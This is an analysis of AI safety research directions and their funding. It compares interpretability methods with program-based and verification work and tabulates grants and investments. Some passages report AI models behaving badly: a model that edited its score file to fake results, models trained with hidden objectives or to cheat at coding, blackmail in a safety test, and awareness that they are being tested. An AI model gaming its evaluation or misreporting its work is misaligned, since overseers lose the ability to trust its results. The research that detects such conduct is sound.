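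This is stronger evidence for interpretability than anything in AuditBench, because the intervention changed the outcome of a safety test. A developer who ran only the ordinary version of the test would have recorded no blackmail. A more realistic scenario might have revealed the same tendency without access to the model's internals, but such scenarios will probably become harder to write as models get better at recognising tests.

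In the model that Marks and colleagues had trained with a hidden objective, the lens also listed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words, even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have to notice them in a list made up mostly of words like "chat" and "assistant", or compare the list with one from a clean version of the model, which may not exist.

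Gurnee and colleagues also examined cases from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. The lens listed "manipulation" while the model was writing the false values.

The method covers only concepts that match a single token, gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and may miss harmful behaviour that has become routine for the model. In an invited response in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues note that the representations it reads account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activations. A list with no worrying words is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, though a worrying word is a good reason to investigate. In the same collection,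 Nanda independently replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In 2025, Nanda and colleagues argued for an approach they called pragmatic interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe its main idea as working on proxy tasks, which researchers can measure on today's models and which resemble problems they expect in more powerful ones. The audit by Marks and colleagues is an example. Under this approach, researchers should use whatever method works best on the task, even one that ignores the model's internals. Anthropic did something similar when it used steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. This made its safety tests more informative, although nobody had fully explained how the awareness arose.

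The same year, Leo Gao argued for ambitious interpretability, in which researchers keep trying to reverse-engineer the whole model, because partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures or deception in future systems. Gao proposes measuring progress by whether explanations of features predict the features' activity, and whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it explains. Researchers would start with loose standards and tighten them as methods improve. Some researchers also train networks to be easier to interpret, for example by forcing most of the weights to zero. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of reverse-engineering a whole model.

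Advocates of ambitious interpretability are right that if a team examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, the circuit could be in the other 70%. But ambitious research hasn't come close to covering a leading model, so it can't rule out deception either. The pragmatic approach has the better evidence for now, and its work is also more likely to stay useful if the architecture changes. An audit for hidden behaviour can be repeated on any system that answers questions, while a detailed map of one transformer's circuits applies mostly to that transformer.

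### Other kinds of neural network

Research on circuits began with convolutional networks, which recognise images by applying small filters across them, and later spread to language models, which have a different architecture. The idea of features connected into circuits carried over, but researchers had to develop new techniques for attention heads.

State-space models such as Mamba would require another change of method. A transformer's attention heads have access to every earlier token, whereas Mamba compresses everything it has read into a hidden state of fixed size. Mamba has no attention pattern to show which earlier words it is using, so researchers have to trace information through a state that changes with every token. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) calls it an open question whether this compression makes a model's concepts less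 distinct. It also notes that most interpretability research still concerns transformers, although tools for Mamba exist.

Several methods have transferred anyway. Barez and colleagues cite versions of steering, knowledge editing and circuit analysis for Mamba or RWKV, a recurrent design, and say that success has varied. In two of the studies they cite, Paulo and colleagues applied three transformer methods to both architectures and found that most of them worked, and Sharma and colleagues used interventions to locate stored facts in Mamba and then edited them. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports that causal tests on Mamba-2 don't identify a unique circuit. A similar problem arose with the algebra networks, for which successive teams found more than one explanation.

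Diffusion language models are a bigger change because they fill in many tokens at once and revise them over several steps. Many existing experiments measure how an intervention affects the next token, and a diffusion model has no single next token to measure. Diffusion image generators raise a similar problem.

Even differences between transformers can make interpretability harder. Many current models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each activation to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Changing one activation can alter which experts the model uses in later layers, so a researcher can't easily tell whether the activation itself or the switch in experts changed the answer.

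The ratings in this table are judgements based on what each method requires.

| Method or practice | What it requires | Likely value in a non-transformer network |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audits and benchmarks | a system that responds to inputs | almost all |
| Interventions | internal values that researchers can change before rerunning the system | high, once they know where to intervene |
| Probes | recorded activations and labelled examples | high, after retraining |
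| Sparse autoencoders | activations that split into a few active features | uncertain |
| Jacobian lens | layers with measurable effects on a vocabulary of words | moderate for state-space models, lower for diffusion models |
| Analysis of attention heads | attention heads | little or none in a network without attention |

The worked allocation treated all neural networks alike, but the forecasts on transformers and deep learning suggest splitting the 0.75 probability it gave them roughly equally between transformers and other networks. If today's interpretability research keeps 60% of its value in the other networks, its expected usefulness falls from 0.855 to 0.705, and program-based work's share of the budget rises from 25% to 29%. If it keeps only 20%, that share rises to 34%. A funder could also pay interpretability researchers to test their methods on state-space and diffusion models,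 which would cost little compared with building up a separate field.

### Estimates for any architecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC, unrelated to the ARC-AGI benchmark) is trying to avoid this dependence on architecture. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, explains ARC's Matching Sampling Principle. This is the conjecture that for any architecture and level of precision, some method can estimate a system's behaviour from its internal description at least as well as running samples can. The conjecture applies to average performance over random examples of the architecture.

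Such a method must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose every whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Someone checks 1,000 random numbers, and their scores add up to 40. Ordinary sampling estimates the average over all the numbers as 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's kind of estimate assumes that the two scores are about equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. The unchecked scores should therefore cancel out, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

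The same approach could help with rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion conversations, a thousand tests with safe results provide almost no information about that risk, but an estimate based on the model's internal structure might.

ARC's best result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. For networks with random weights, its algorithm estimates the average output on random inputs more efficiently, on average, than sampling does. Real models have trained weights, which contain structure that random weights lack. ARC hopes to record this structure as it forms during training and use it to improve the estimates, but the researcher admits ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of this kind.

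The researcher suggests that academics could extend the work to transformers and to Turing machines, which are abstract computers that can run any program. If they succeeded, the results would be useful whichever AI design dominated. But each architecture currently needs its own estimator, so ARC's research is unlikely to succeed, though its results would transfer unusually well to other architectures if it did.

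### When some of the behaviour is in code

In a hybrid system, interpretability is most useful when the network makes most of the decisions. If the network only searches for a program, as DreamCoder's does, interpreting the network reveals little about what the finished program will do in a new situation.

Interpretability could also identify models whose code needs closer inspection. Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. One request was for a function to validate credit card numbers. At the first word of the reply, which the researchers had fixed as "I", the lens listed "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". Across all the requests, the lens often listed such words at that position for this model, but almost never for a clean one.

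The lens can't show whether any line of code is wrong, or which one, so it doesn't replace formal verification. But the two could be especially useful together when a specification is incomplete, because a warning from the lens would give reviewers a reason to look beyond what the proof covers.

Tracing a cause from the network into the code and back is harder. The Jacobian lens relies on tiny changes having measurable effects, but ordinary programs often respond in jumps, as when a number passes a threshold. Researchers can avoid this problem with interventions, in which they change an activation or a program variable, rerun the whole system and compare the results. A hybrid may also store plans in files or in a library of functions, where a probe on the network can't detect them until the network reads them back. People could inspect those files directly if the system keeps them in a form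 they can read.

If program-based systems dominate, most interpretability methods will have nothing to analyse. Software engineers already know how to debug a program by changing a variable and rerunning it. Experience with audits would still be useful, because people could miss unwanted behaviour in a large synthesised program even if they can read every line. But much of that experience comes from behavioural testing, so the worked allocation's score of 0.1 for interpretability remains reasonable.

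## Experiments that carry tools from one bet to the other

In the worked allocation, program-based work has a transfer value of only 0.1, which is its score for the outcome where neural networks dominate. The budget is fairly sensitive to this value. With the other numbers unchanged, raising it to 0.3 would increase the share for program-based work from 25% to 34%, while lowering it to zero would reduce the share to about 20%.

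The best evidence comes from experiments that use programs to explain or replace parts of neural networks. These methods work well on small networks that do simple tasks, but they have turned very little of any large model into code that a safety researcher could rely on. Tools for proving things about programs have transferred better than specialised methods for finding programs.

### From a recurrent network to Python

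MIPS, the 2024 method that turns a small recurrent network into Python, shows what a complete translation involves. At each step the network combines its previous hidden state **h** with the next input item **x**, and then calculates an output **y** from the result:

**h**ᵢ = *f*(**h**ᵢ₋₁, **x**ᵢ)  **y**ᵢ = *g*(**h**ᵢ)

Michaud and colleagues' MIPS trains networks of different sizes and keeps the smallest one that gets every test example right. Many sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so MIPS transforms the weights into a simpler equivalent set and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Finally, it translates the hidden states into bits or whole numbers and searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce *f* and *g*.

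When the task was to add two binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters. Two bits have four possible combinations, so the clusters could stand for an output digit and a carry. MIPS tried all 24 ways of matching clusters to combinations and kept the one that gave the shortest program. That program used the method children learn at school, in which each step adds two digits and the carry from the step before. Michaud and colleagues then used the verifier Dafny to prove that the program adds binary numbers of any length, although they had to do the verification by hand.

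The simplification step makes programs much easier to read. Without it, the program for adding the last five numbers in a list was full of unexplained constants such as 198 and 483, whereas the simplified program just stored those numbers and added them.

MIPS and GPT-4 Turbo often solved different tasks, and together they solved 43 of the 62 test tasks. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4 Turbo received a pair of ten-element lists and had three attempts, while the networks behind MIPS trained on at least 10,000 batches of 4,096 examples. GPT-4 Turbo is also long out of date, so the 13 tasks that only MIPS solved don't show that MIPS would add anything to a current language model.

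MIPS failed on some networks because their hidden states were slightly noisy. The noise put a few wrong entries in the table that MIPS had to fit with a formula, and no simple formula fits a table with mistakes in it. Other networks stored information as a continuous quantity, so there were no clusters to find. Matching clusters to bits by brute force also becomes impractical as the number of bits grows. Two bits allow 24 matches, three allow 40,320, and four allow about 21 trillion. A language model's activations contain thousands of numbers, so to explain one, MIPS would need a different method at this step, not just more computing power.

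### Programs for attention heads

A less ambitious approach is to explain one component at a time and accept an approximate answer. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried this on attention heads by testing whether a Python program could predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone. The pattern is a table of weights that shows, for each token, how the head divides its attention among the tokens it can access.

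They first recorded each head's patterns on simple children's stories. They gave a summary of the strongest weights to a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, and asked it to write a program. They then showed the model its best and worst predictions and let it revise the program once. The final library had 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, and cost about $150 in API fees.

The score for a program is the overlap between the real pattern *A* and the predicted pattern *Â*:

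overlap = Σ min(*A*, *Â*) / Σ max(*A*, *Â*)

Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and 0.2 on the previous one, while a program puts all of its attention on the first token. Adding up the smaller of the two values at each token gives 0.8, and adding up the larger gives 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. A program can therefore score fairly well while missing one of the two things a head does.

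When each head used the best program written for any head in the same model, the mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. BERT, which also attends to later tokens, did worse. The GPT-2 and TinyLlama figures conflict with the paper's appendix, which gives means of 61% and 67%.

The appendix also shows how much the scores depend on choosing from the whole library. On average, the program written for a TinyLlama head had an overlap of only 28% with that head, and for 99.9% of the heads, a program written for another head did better. This suggests that the library mostly contains common patterns that roughly fit many heads, and few explanations of how the heads differ.

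High overlap doesn't prove that a program captures what a head does for the model, so Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads' attention patterns with the programs' predictions, starting with the best matches. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Replacing 25% of heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across the three models other than BERT. On six question-answering benchmarks, they could replace 30–40% of heads without a significant loss. They concluded that programs can almost completely capture the role of up to that share of heads.

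The pruning baseline undermines this conclusion. Hayes and colleagues also deleted heads in the same order without replacing them. On the benchmarks, deletion did about as well as the programs until roughly half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's were gone. If a model answers just as well without a head, its answers can't show whether a program has captured that head's role. Many of the best-matched programs mostly point to the first token, and Hayes and colleagues think many of the heads these programs replace contribute almost nothing.

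The benchmarks also have too few questions to detect small losses. Each has 200, so the standard error for a model that gets half of them right is about 3.5 percentage points.

Perplexity gives better evidence for the programs. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced, after which the programs did better. The programs capture something useful, but the share of heads they explain must be well below 30–40%, and the experiment doesn't measure that share.

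Average overlap may be the wrong measure for safety. Hayes and colleagues note that some heads attend mainly to the first token but occasionally do something else. A program that leaves out the occasional behaviour would still score well, even though auditors are often looking for rare behaviours.

### A program that the model can work around

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) required exact answers, but on a much narrower task. A model the size of GPT-2 had to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation. Somani first looked for a small circuit that already did this. The best one he found was wrong on one of 512 new prompts. For the very similar task of closing brackets, the only circuit that got all 512 right used all 144 of the model's attention heads.

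Somani then replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs and retrained the whole model. The model learned to give the right answers, but it still gave them when he removed both programs, so the code wasn't responsible for the behaviour. To keep the model from learning to bypass the programs, he retrained only the weights that carry information into and out of the replaced heads.

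The final circuit needed only one of the programs. A verifier took about 67 seconds to prove that the circuit chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, even if each of its final internal values changes by up to 0.01. The proof doesn't cover other prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list.

Even before he changed anything, the model got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right with both heads switched off, so it had another route to the same answer both before and after the change. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make a network safe by replacing a dangerous component with verified code. They would also have to show that the rest of the network can't produce the same behaviour, and a proof about the new component doesn't show that.

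Other researchers are adapting verification tools in similar ways. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits that provably match a network's behaviour and from which no single part can be removed without breaking the match. *BlockCert* (2025) gives each mechanism extracted from a transformer a certificate that a small program can check. It borrows this idea from proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it is safe to run. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), formal approaches to whole models and to circuits still work only on small models, because the proofs are hard to scale.

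### Networks built to be readable

Programs can also help interpretability researchers test their methods by supplying networks whose explanations are already known. Tracr builds such networks by compiling programs written in RASP, a language whose commands correspond to parts of a transformer. RASP's "select" command specifies which positions to read, and "aggregate" combines what is there, as an attention head does. Other commands change each position separately, as the layers between attention steps do.

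*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections for such tests, with 121 and 86 programs. The paper explains that these are easier than real cases because each attention head in a compiled network either attends to a position or ignores it, and the network often has more layers than it needs. Some researchers therefore convert compiled networks into ones with more realistic weights. These collections are a modest success in carrying tools from one bet to the other.

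Transformer Programs, the constrained networks that can be converted into Python, reverse the process. Each head reads variables from labelled slots and writes its result to a new slot. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, the method reached more than 99% accuracy on five of seven small tasks. It scored 76.1 on a standard test of finding names in news articles, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer.

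The restrictions reduced accuracy much more on harder problems. With longer inputs and larger vocabularies, the gap between Transformer Programs and ordinary transformers grew to more than 50%. The learned code also differed from what a programmer would write. A sorting program of about 300 lines used rules of thumb, such as looking for a 1 near the start of the output and a 4 later on. The researchers blame the training method more than the language, because they could write better programs by hand than training found.

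Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, removed the need for special training. They translated ordinary small transformers into a variant of RASP, then deleted every line that made little difference to the output. The translation of a four-layer network that finds the most common letter in a string shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three. For sorting, they recovered essentially the rule that Urdshals and Urdshals had found by hand, which is to look for the next larger number.

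Their method worked when the network had learned a general procedure. They trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 items and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Among networks that could handle the longer inputs, the method recovered programs from those trained on eight algorithmic tasks and from 9 of the 14 trained on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. It failed on every task where networks couldn't handle the longer inputs. A recovered program only had to match the network on 90% of inputs, which is much too low for a safety guarantee.

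This pattern limits what a funder can expect. Language models learn from extremely varied text, and Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could describe an entire model. They are more hopeful about particular skills, because one program they recovered finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, as induction heads do in real language models.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) made networks easier to read without requiring them to be programs. The researchers trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

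One circuit closes quotations, the task that Somani studied. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a single attention head then copies the type to the end. Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging the number of open brackets over the text. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. They confirmed this, and found that very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability, which had not been made readable.

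The method is hard to scale because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues say it would be infeasible to train a leading model this way or to use the method to explain one completely. They suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, or using them to study a narrow behaviour such as deception in an existing model. For the second, they train "bridges" that translate activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one. In early tests, changing the sparse model's representation of quotation type made the ordinary model more likely to output the other quotation mark.

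These models may be readable beyond a few chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of their remaining weights can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights of ordinary models.

### How much of a leading model these methods reach

| Method | Largest network tested | What it explains or replaces | Main limitation |
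|---|---|---|---|
| MIPS | recurrent network with at most 81 hidden values | whole network, on 32 of 62 tasks | needs hidden states that form clean bits or whole numbers |
| Programs for attention heads | Llama-3B | where heads look | many of the best-matched heads are nearly unnecessary |
| Somani's verified circuit | GPT-2-sized model | one choice between two symbols | covers 1,280 prompts, and the model has a backup route |
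| Transformer Programs | small transformers | whole network | large loss of accuracy on harder tasks |
| Decompiling to RASP | four-layer transformer | whole network, if it learned a general procedure | needs to match only 90% of inputs |
| Weight-sparse transformers | tens of millions of non-zero weights | circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |

None of these experiments involved a leading model. Even in GPT-2, turning a quarter of the attention patterns into code replaces only about 3% of the weights, because roughly 14 million of the model's approximately 124 million weights determine which tokens its heads attend to. The other weights still determine what information each head copies and how the model uses it.

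Any figure for the share of a leading model's behaviours that have been explained would be a guess, because there is no standard way to count behaviours. The share with explanations exact enough to support a proof is effectively zero. Approximate explanations may cover some common, simple operations, such as copying text or closing brackets, but nobody has extracted a program for deception or for how a model chooses its goals. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

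The methods are young and language models now make much of the work easier, which is a good reason to expect many more explanations of simple components. It is a weaker reason to expect complete explanations, because Somani's backup route and the failures of MIPS come from how networks represent information, and making code easier to write doesn't change that.

### Using interpretability to find programs

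MIPS also carries tools in the other direction, since its purpose was to use interpretability for program synthesis. A network learns an algorithm in training without human code to copy, and MIPS extracts that algorithm as a program that can run without the network. In principle this could discover algorithms that no programmer has thought of, although the examples Michaud and colleagues present, such as binary addition, are familiar.

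*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) provides stronger guarantees for a similar approach. It extracts algorithms from trained neural controllers, which choose the next action in a calculation, and proves that they do binary and decimal arithmetic correctly on numbers of any length. GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs and the researchers verified them.

This result successfully combines both kinds of research, but on arithmetic, which already has good programs. A developer who wants a program today can usually ask a language model to write it instead of training a second network and extracting the program from that. Extraction would be more useful for skills that networks have but nobody can write down, though there is no evidence yet that it works on those. Interpretability may be more immediately useful for checking code than for extracting it, as in the experiment where the Jacobian lens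 listed words such as "fraud" before a model wrote its program.

### Complements or hedges

Two lines of research are complements if progress in one makes the other more valuable. Interpretability and program-based work could become complements if neural networks dominate. Researchers would use interpretability to locate the mechanism behind a behaviour, write a program that describes precisely what the mechanism does, and check that description with a verifier. Suppose interpretability has a 0.3 chance of finding the mechanism, and program-based tools then have a 0.3 chance of proving something useful about it. The combination has a 0.09 chance of success, which falls to zero if a funder drops either part.

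That is a reason to fund both, but the combination fails whenever interpretability does, so it isn't a hedge. Grants for describing networks as programs therefore still belong in the interpretability budget.

If researchers could extract a complete program from a capable network, developers could train the network, deploy the program and discard the weights. Interpretability would then have made program-based AI possible, and both bets would succeed. But extraction has worked only on small networks doing narrow tasks, so this possibility should count for very little in a budget.

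The experiments also show that some kinds of program-based work transfer better than others. Verification tools have the best record, since researchers have already applied them to extracted programs and small circuits. The case is much weaker for program search methods designed for readable AI, such as DreamCoder's. Hayes and colleagues got their programs from a general-purpose language model and built no library of reusable parts, so they benefited more from progress in neural networks than from research on program-based AI.

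A reasonable guess is a transfer score of 0.2 for verification tools and 0.02 for specialised program search. If the other numbers in the worked allocation stayed the same, program-based work would get 30% of the budget with the first score and 21% with the second. The original 0.1 is still defensible as an average, but a funder choosing between particular projects should use separate scores.

Repeating the head-replacement test on a larger open model would be inexpensive and could justify changing the scores. The test would use only heads whose deletion clearly harms the model's performance, and would measure how much of that loss the programs restore. If programs restored most of it for half of those heads, including on unusual inputs, a score of 0.3 for this kind of work would be reasonable. If they restored little, the 16% rise in perplexity would mostly reflect how many heads a model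 can do without.

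## How money, researchers and papers are divided

If returns are logarithmic, the value of the next grant depends on how much a field already spends, so a funder needs to know the current split. No single record shows it, because funders label similar grants differently, AI developers seldom publish their research teams' budgets, and lists of AI safety funding often omit the government programmes that matter most to program-based work. Estimates of program-based work's share can range from almost nothing to almost everything, depending on what a funder counts.

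### Papers and labelled grants

A dataset compiled in July 2026 covers AI safety from 2005 to mid-2026. It links 323 events, such as grants, publications and new organisations, to 129 actors and 18 research directions. It also includes paper counts, which come from searching titles and abstracts for phrases typical of each direction. For interpretability, the search covers mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing. It excludes the word "interpretability" on its own, which had brought in a lot of general machine-learning research.

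The search found about 34 interpretability papers from 2020 and 657 from 2025. A separate search for AI safety papers of all kinds counted each paper once:

| Year | Interpretability papers | All AI safety papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

The ratios are approximate because the two searches use different phrases, and an interpretability paper that never mentions safety may appear only in the first. The ratios still suggest that interpretability has grown about as fast as the rest of the field and hasn't displaced it.

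Interpretability has a much smaller share of grant money than of papers. The dataset lists 79 grants totalling $763.6 million, of which about $1.04 million, or 0.14%, is labelled interpretability. Evaluations of AI systems received $96.7 million, and field-building, which includes training programmes and fellowships, received $326.1 million. The compiler calculates that interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from its grants at the field's average number of papers per dollar.

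Program-based work has no comparable paper count, since formal verification and program synthesis aren't among the directions the dataset covers. A search for safety phrases would miss many relevant papers, because researchers who work on verified code tend to use the vocabulary of programming-language research. Counting every program synthesis paper would be just as misleading, because most are unrelated to AI safety.

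### Why the interpretability figure is too low

The $1.04 million total must leave out at least one of three Open Philanthropy grants, which together come to about $1.54 million. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave Northeastern University $562,128 over two years for David Bau's research on interpreting large language models. It gave Stanford $743,500 in April 2025 for work led by Christopher Potts, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research*. Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* records the third grant, for $230,000.

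Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* also lists $1,557,000 for Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. The grant is titled "Operating Expenses", so a search for interpretability grants wouldn't find it. Adding it brings the total to about $3.1 million. Using that total and changing nothing else reduces the gap between papers and money from a factor of 37 to about 12.

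The dataset also covers only a small part of all grants. It lists 79, while Coefficient Giving's main AI fund made 189 in 2025 alone. It records grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor to AI safety, as yearly totals, so any interpretability grants in those totals aren't labeled as such. Manifund's *Trace* covers more than 4,900 grants, but AI assigned most of its cause labels, and some of its totals are guesses for funders that don't report their donations.

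New funding is also coming. According to Ohio State's *Event Recap*, Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds academic research, offered $300,000 to $1 million per award in 2026 for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. Four awards of the smallest size would total more than all the interpretability funding in the dataset. Applications closed in May, but according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Schmidt had still not announced any winners by 1 November.

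### Companies that pay for interpretability

The biggest omission is corporate money. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for understanding and editing neural networks, raised $50 million in its Series A (*Announcing our $50M Series A*). In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). The July dataset includes only the first round, although the second came five months before the dataset was published. The dataset also separates investments from grants, which is reasonable because investors expect a return.

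The two rounds total $200 million, about 65 times the four grants above. Only some of this will pay for safety research. Goodfire presents interpretability as a way to make AI safer, but also uses it to improve customers' models and make scientific discoveries. The company reports halving a language model's hallucinations and finding a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers by examining a biological model. These methods may help safety researchers, but customers will influence which problems Goodfire works on.

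Demand for interpretability may be growing. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. A purchase for more than $5 billion would have exceeded the $3.5 billion total of all the AI safety grants in *Trace*, but it would not have appeared in any grant database.

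The same is true of the developers' own teams. Anthropic built the Jacobian lens, OpenAI trained the weight-sparse transformers, and Google DeepMind ran the tests that led it to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. All three paid for this research from their own budgets. If developers together employed 100 interpretability researchers at $1 million each per year, including computing, they would spend $100 million a year. The headcount and the cost per researcher are only illustrations, but even a quarter of that total would be several times the grants labeled as interpretability.

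Staff numbers are also poorly documented. The dataset includes 24 new AI safety organisations in 2024, a record, many of them with one to five people. At least six of the new organisations in this period specialise in interpretability, including Goodfire, Transluce and Simplex. None of those named in the dataset specialises in program synthesis. This is weak evidence about the number of researchers, because verification specialists can work on safety in a computer science department without founding an organisation.

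### The largest funders

The total available to AI safety is growing quickly, and most of it comes from very few sources. These are the largest philanthropic funders in Manifund's bulletin, apart from pooled grant rounds:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | public grant lists for 2025, stated plan for 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | estimate from grants it said it was finalising |
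| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | a staff member's post and a hiring page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | upper limit for all its focus areas in 2026 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | published recommendations |

Funding listed in the bulletin totals about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. If it decided to protect against a change of architecture, it could spend more on this than all the smaller funders combined.

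The $409 million is a rough measure of Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending. Manifund added $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund to $85.0 million from a fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risks, which isn't limited to AI. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reports committing $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. The 2025 figure is more than its public list shows for the whole AI fund, so the list must be incomplete.

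The two sources also describe the $1 billion for 2026 differently. Manifund's bulletin describes it as an allocation for catastrophic risks as a whole. Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building, and counts more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. It committed $352 million to the AI areas in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Any estimate of the present split based on 2025 grants is therefore out of date.

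### Where the Resolution grant belongs

The best example of this growth is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Timaeus merged into Resolution, which also includes researchers from UK AISI's alignment team. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026), $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

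Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, list five areas they might cover:

- scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI that is more capable than they are, such as debate
- learning theory, which studies what neural networks learn and why
- heuristic arguments, the kind of estimates from a model's internals that ARC works on
- game theory, including the design of rules that make good behaviour pay
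- "personas", or simple patterns that run through a model's behaviour

This is mostly a bet on neural networks. Timaeus contributes singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the many sets of weights that fit the same data affect what a network learns. *Announcing Timaeus* paired it with developmental interpretability, which tracks a network's structure as it forms. Irving and colleagues also want to prove that an AI's chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training and data. They plan to prove this under simplifying assumptions, not for neural networks themselves, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can.

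Very little of this research is program-based, since a proof about a training method doesn't need a readable program. Some of it should still be useful if AI architectures change. A theorem about debate between two AIs could apply to any pair of systems that can argue, while a theory of how gradual changes to weights produce a skill would be of little use for a system without weights.

Only part of Resolution's work fits the definition of mechanistic interpretability. Of its five research areas, learning theory and heuristic arguments overlap most with interpretability. If the $160 million grant were divided equally among the five, those two would receive $64 million, but Resolution plans to start with only some of the areas and may add others. Counting the whole grant would overstate interpretability funding, while excluding it would omit some of the field's largest new funding.

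### Money for program-based work

The largest clearly relevant sum is £59 million, or about $74 million, for Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme around the paper's proposal, so the money mainly supports work on programs as output. The sum is planned spending over several years, and ARIA has since moved some of the money.

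Funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, is harder to count. Its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning and aims for systems whose behaviour engineers can assure. It fits the hybrid outcome well, but it isn't among the itemised grants in the July dataset. The DARPA money in the dataset is $10 million for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which aims to defend machine learning from manipulated inputs. This work doesn't rely on explicit programs, but a keyword search could easily misclassify it as program-based safety because of the word "guaranteeing".

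The dataset lists $20 million for another US programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems at the National Science Foundation (NSF). It funds research on making machine-learning systems reliably safe, some of which uses formal methods. DARPA and the NSF also run AI Forge, which offers awards of about $1.5 million for university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Assurance could include formal verification, but the call has a single budget with no set split between verification and interpretability.

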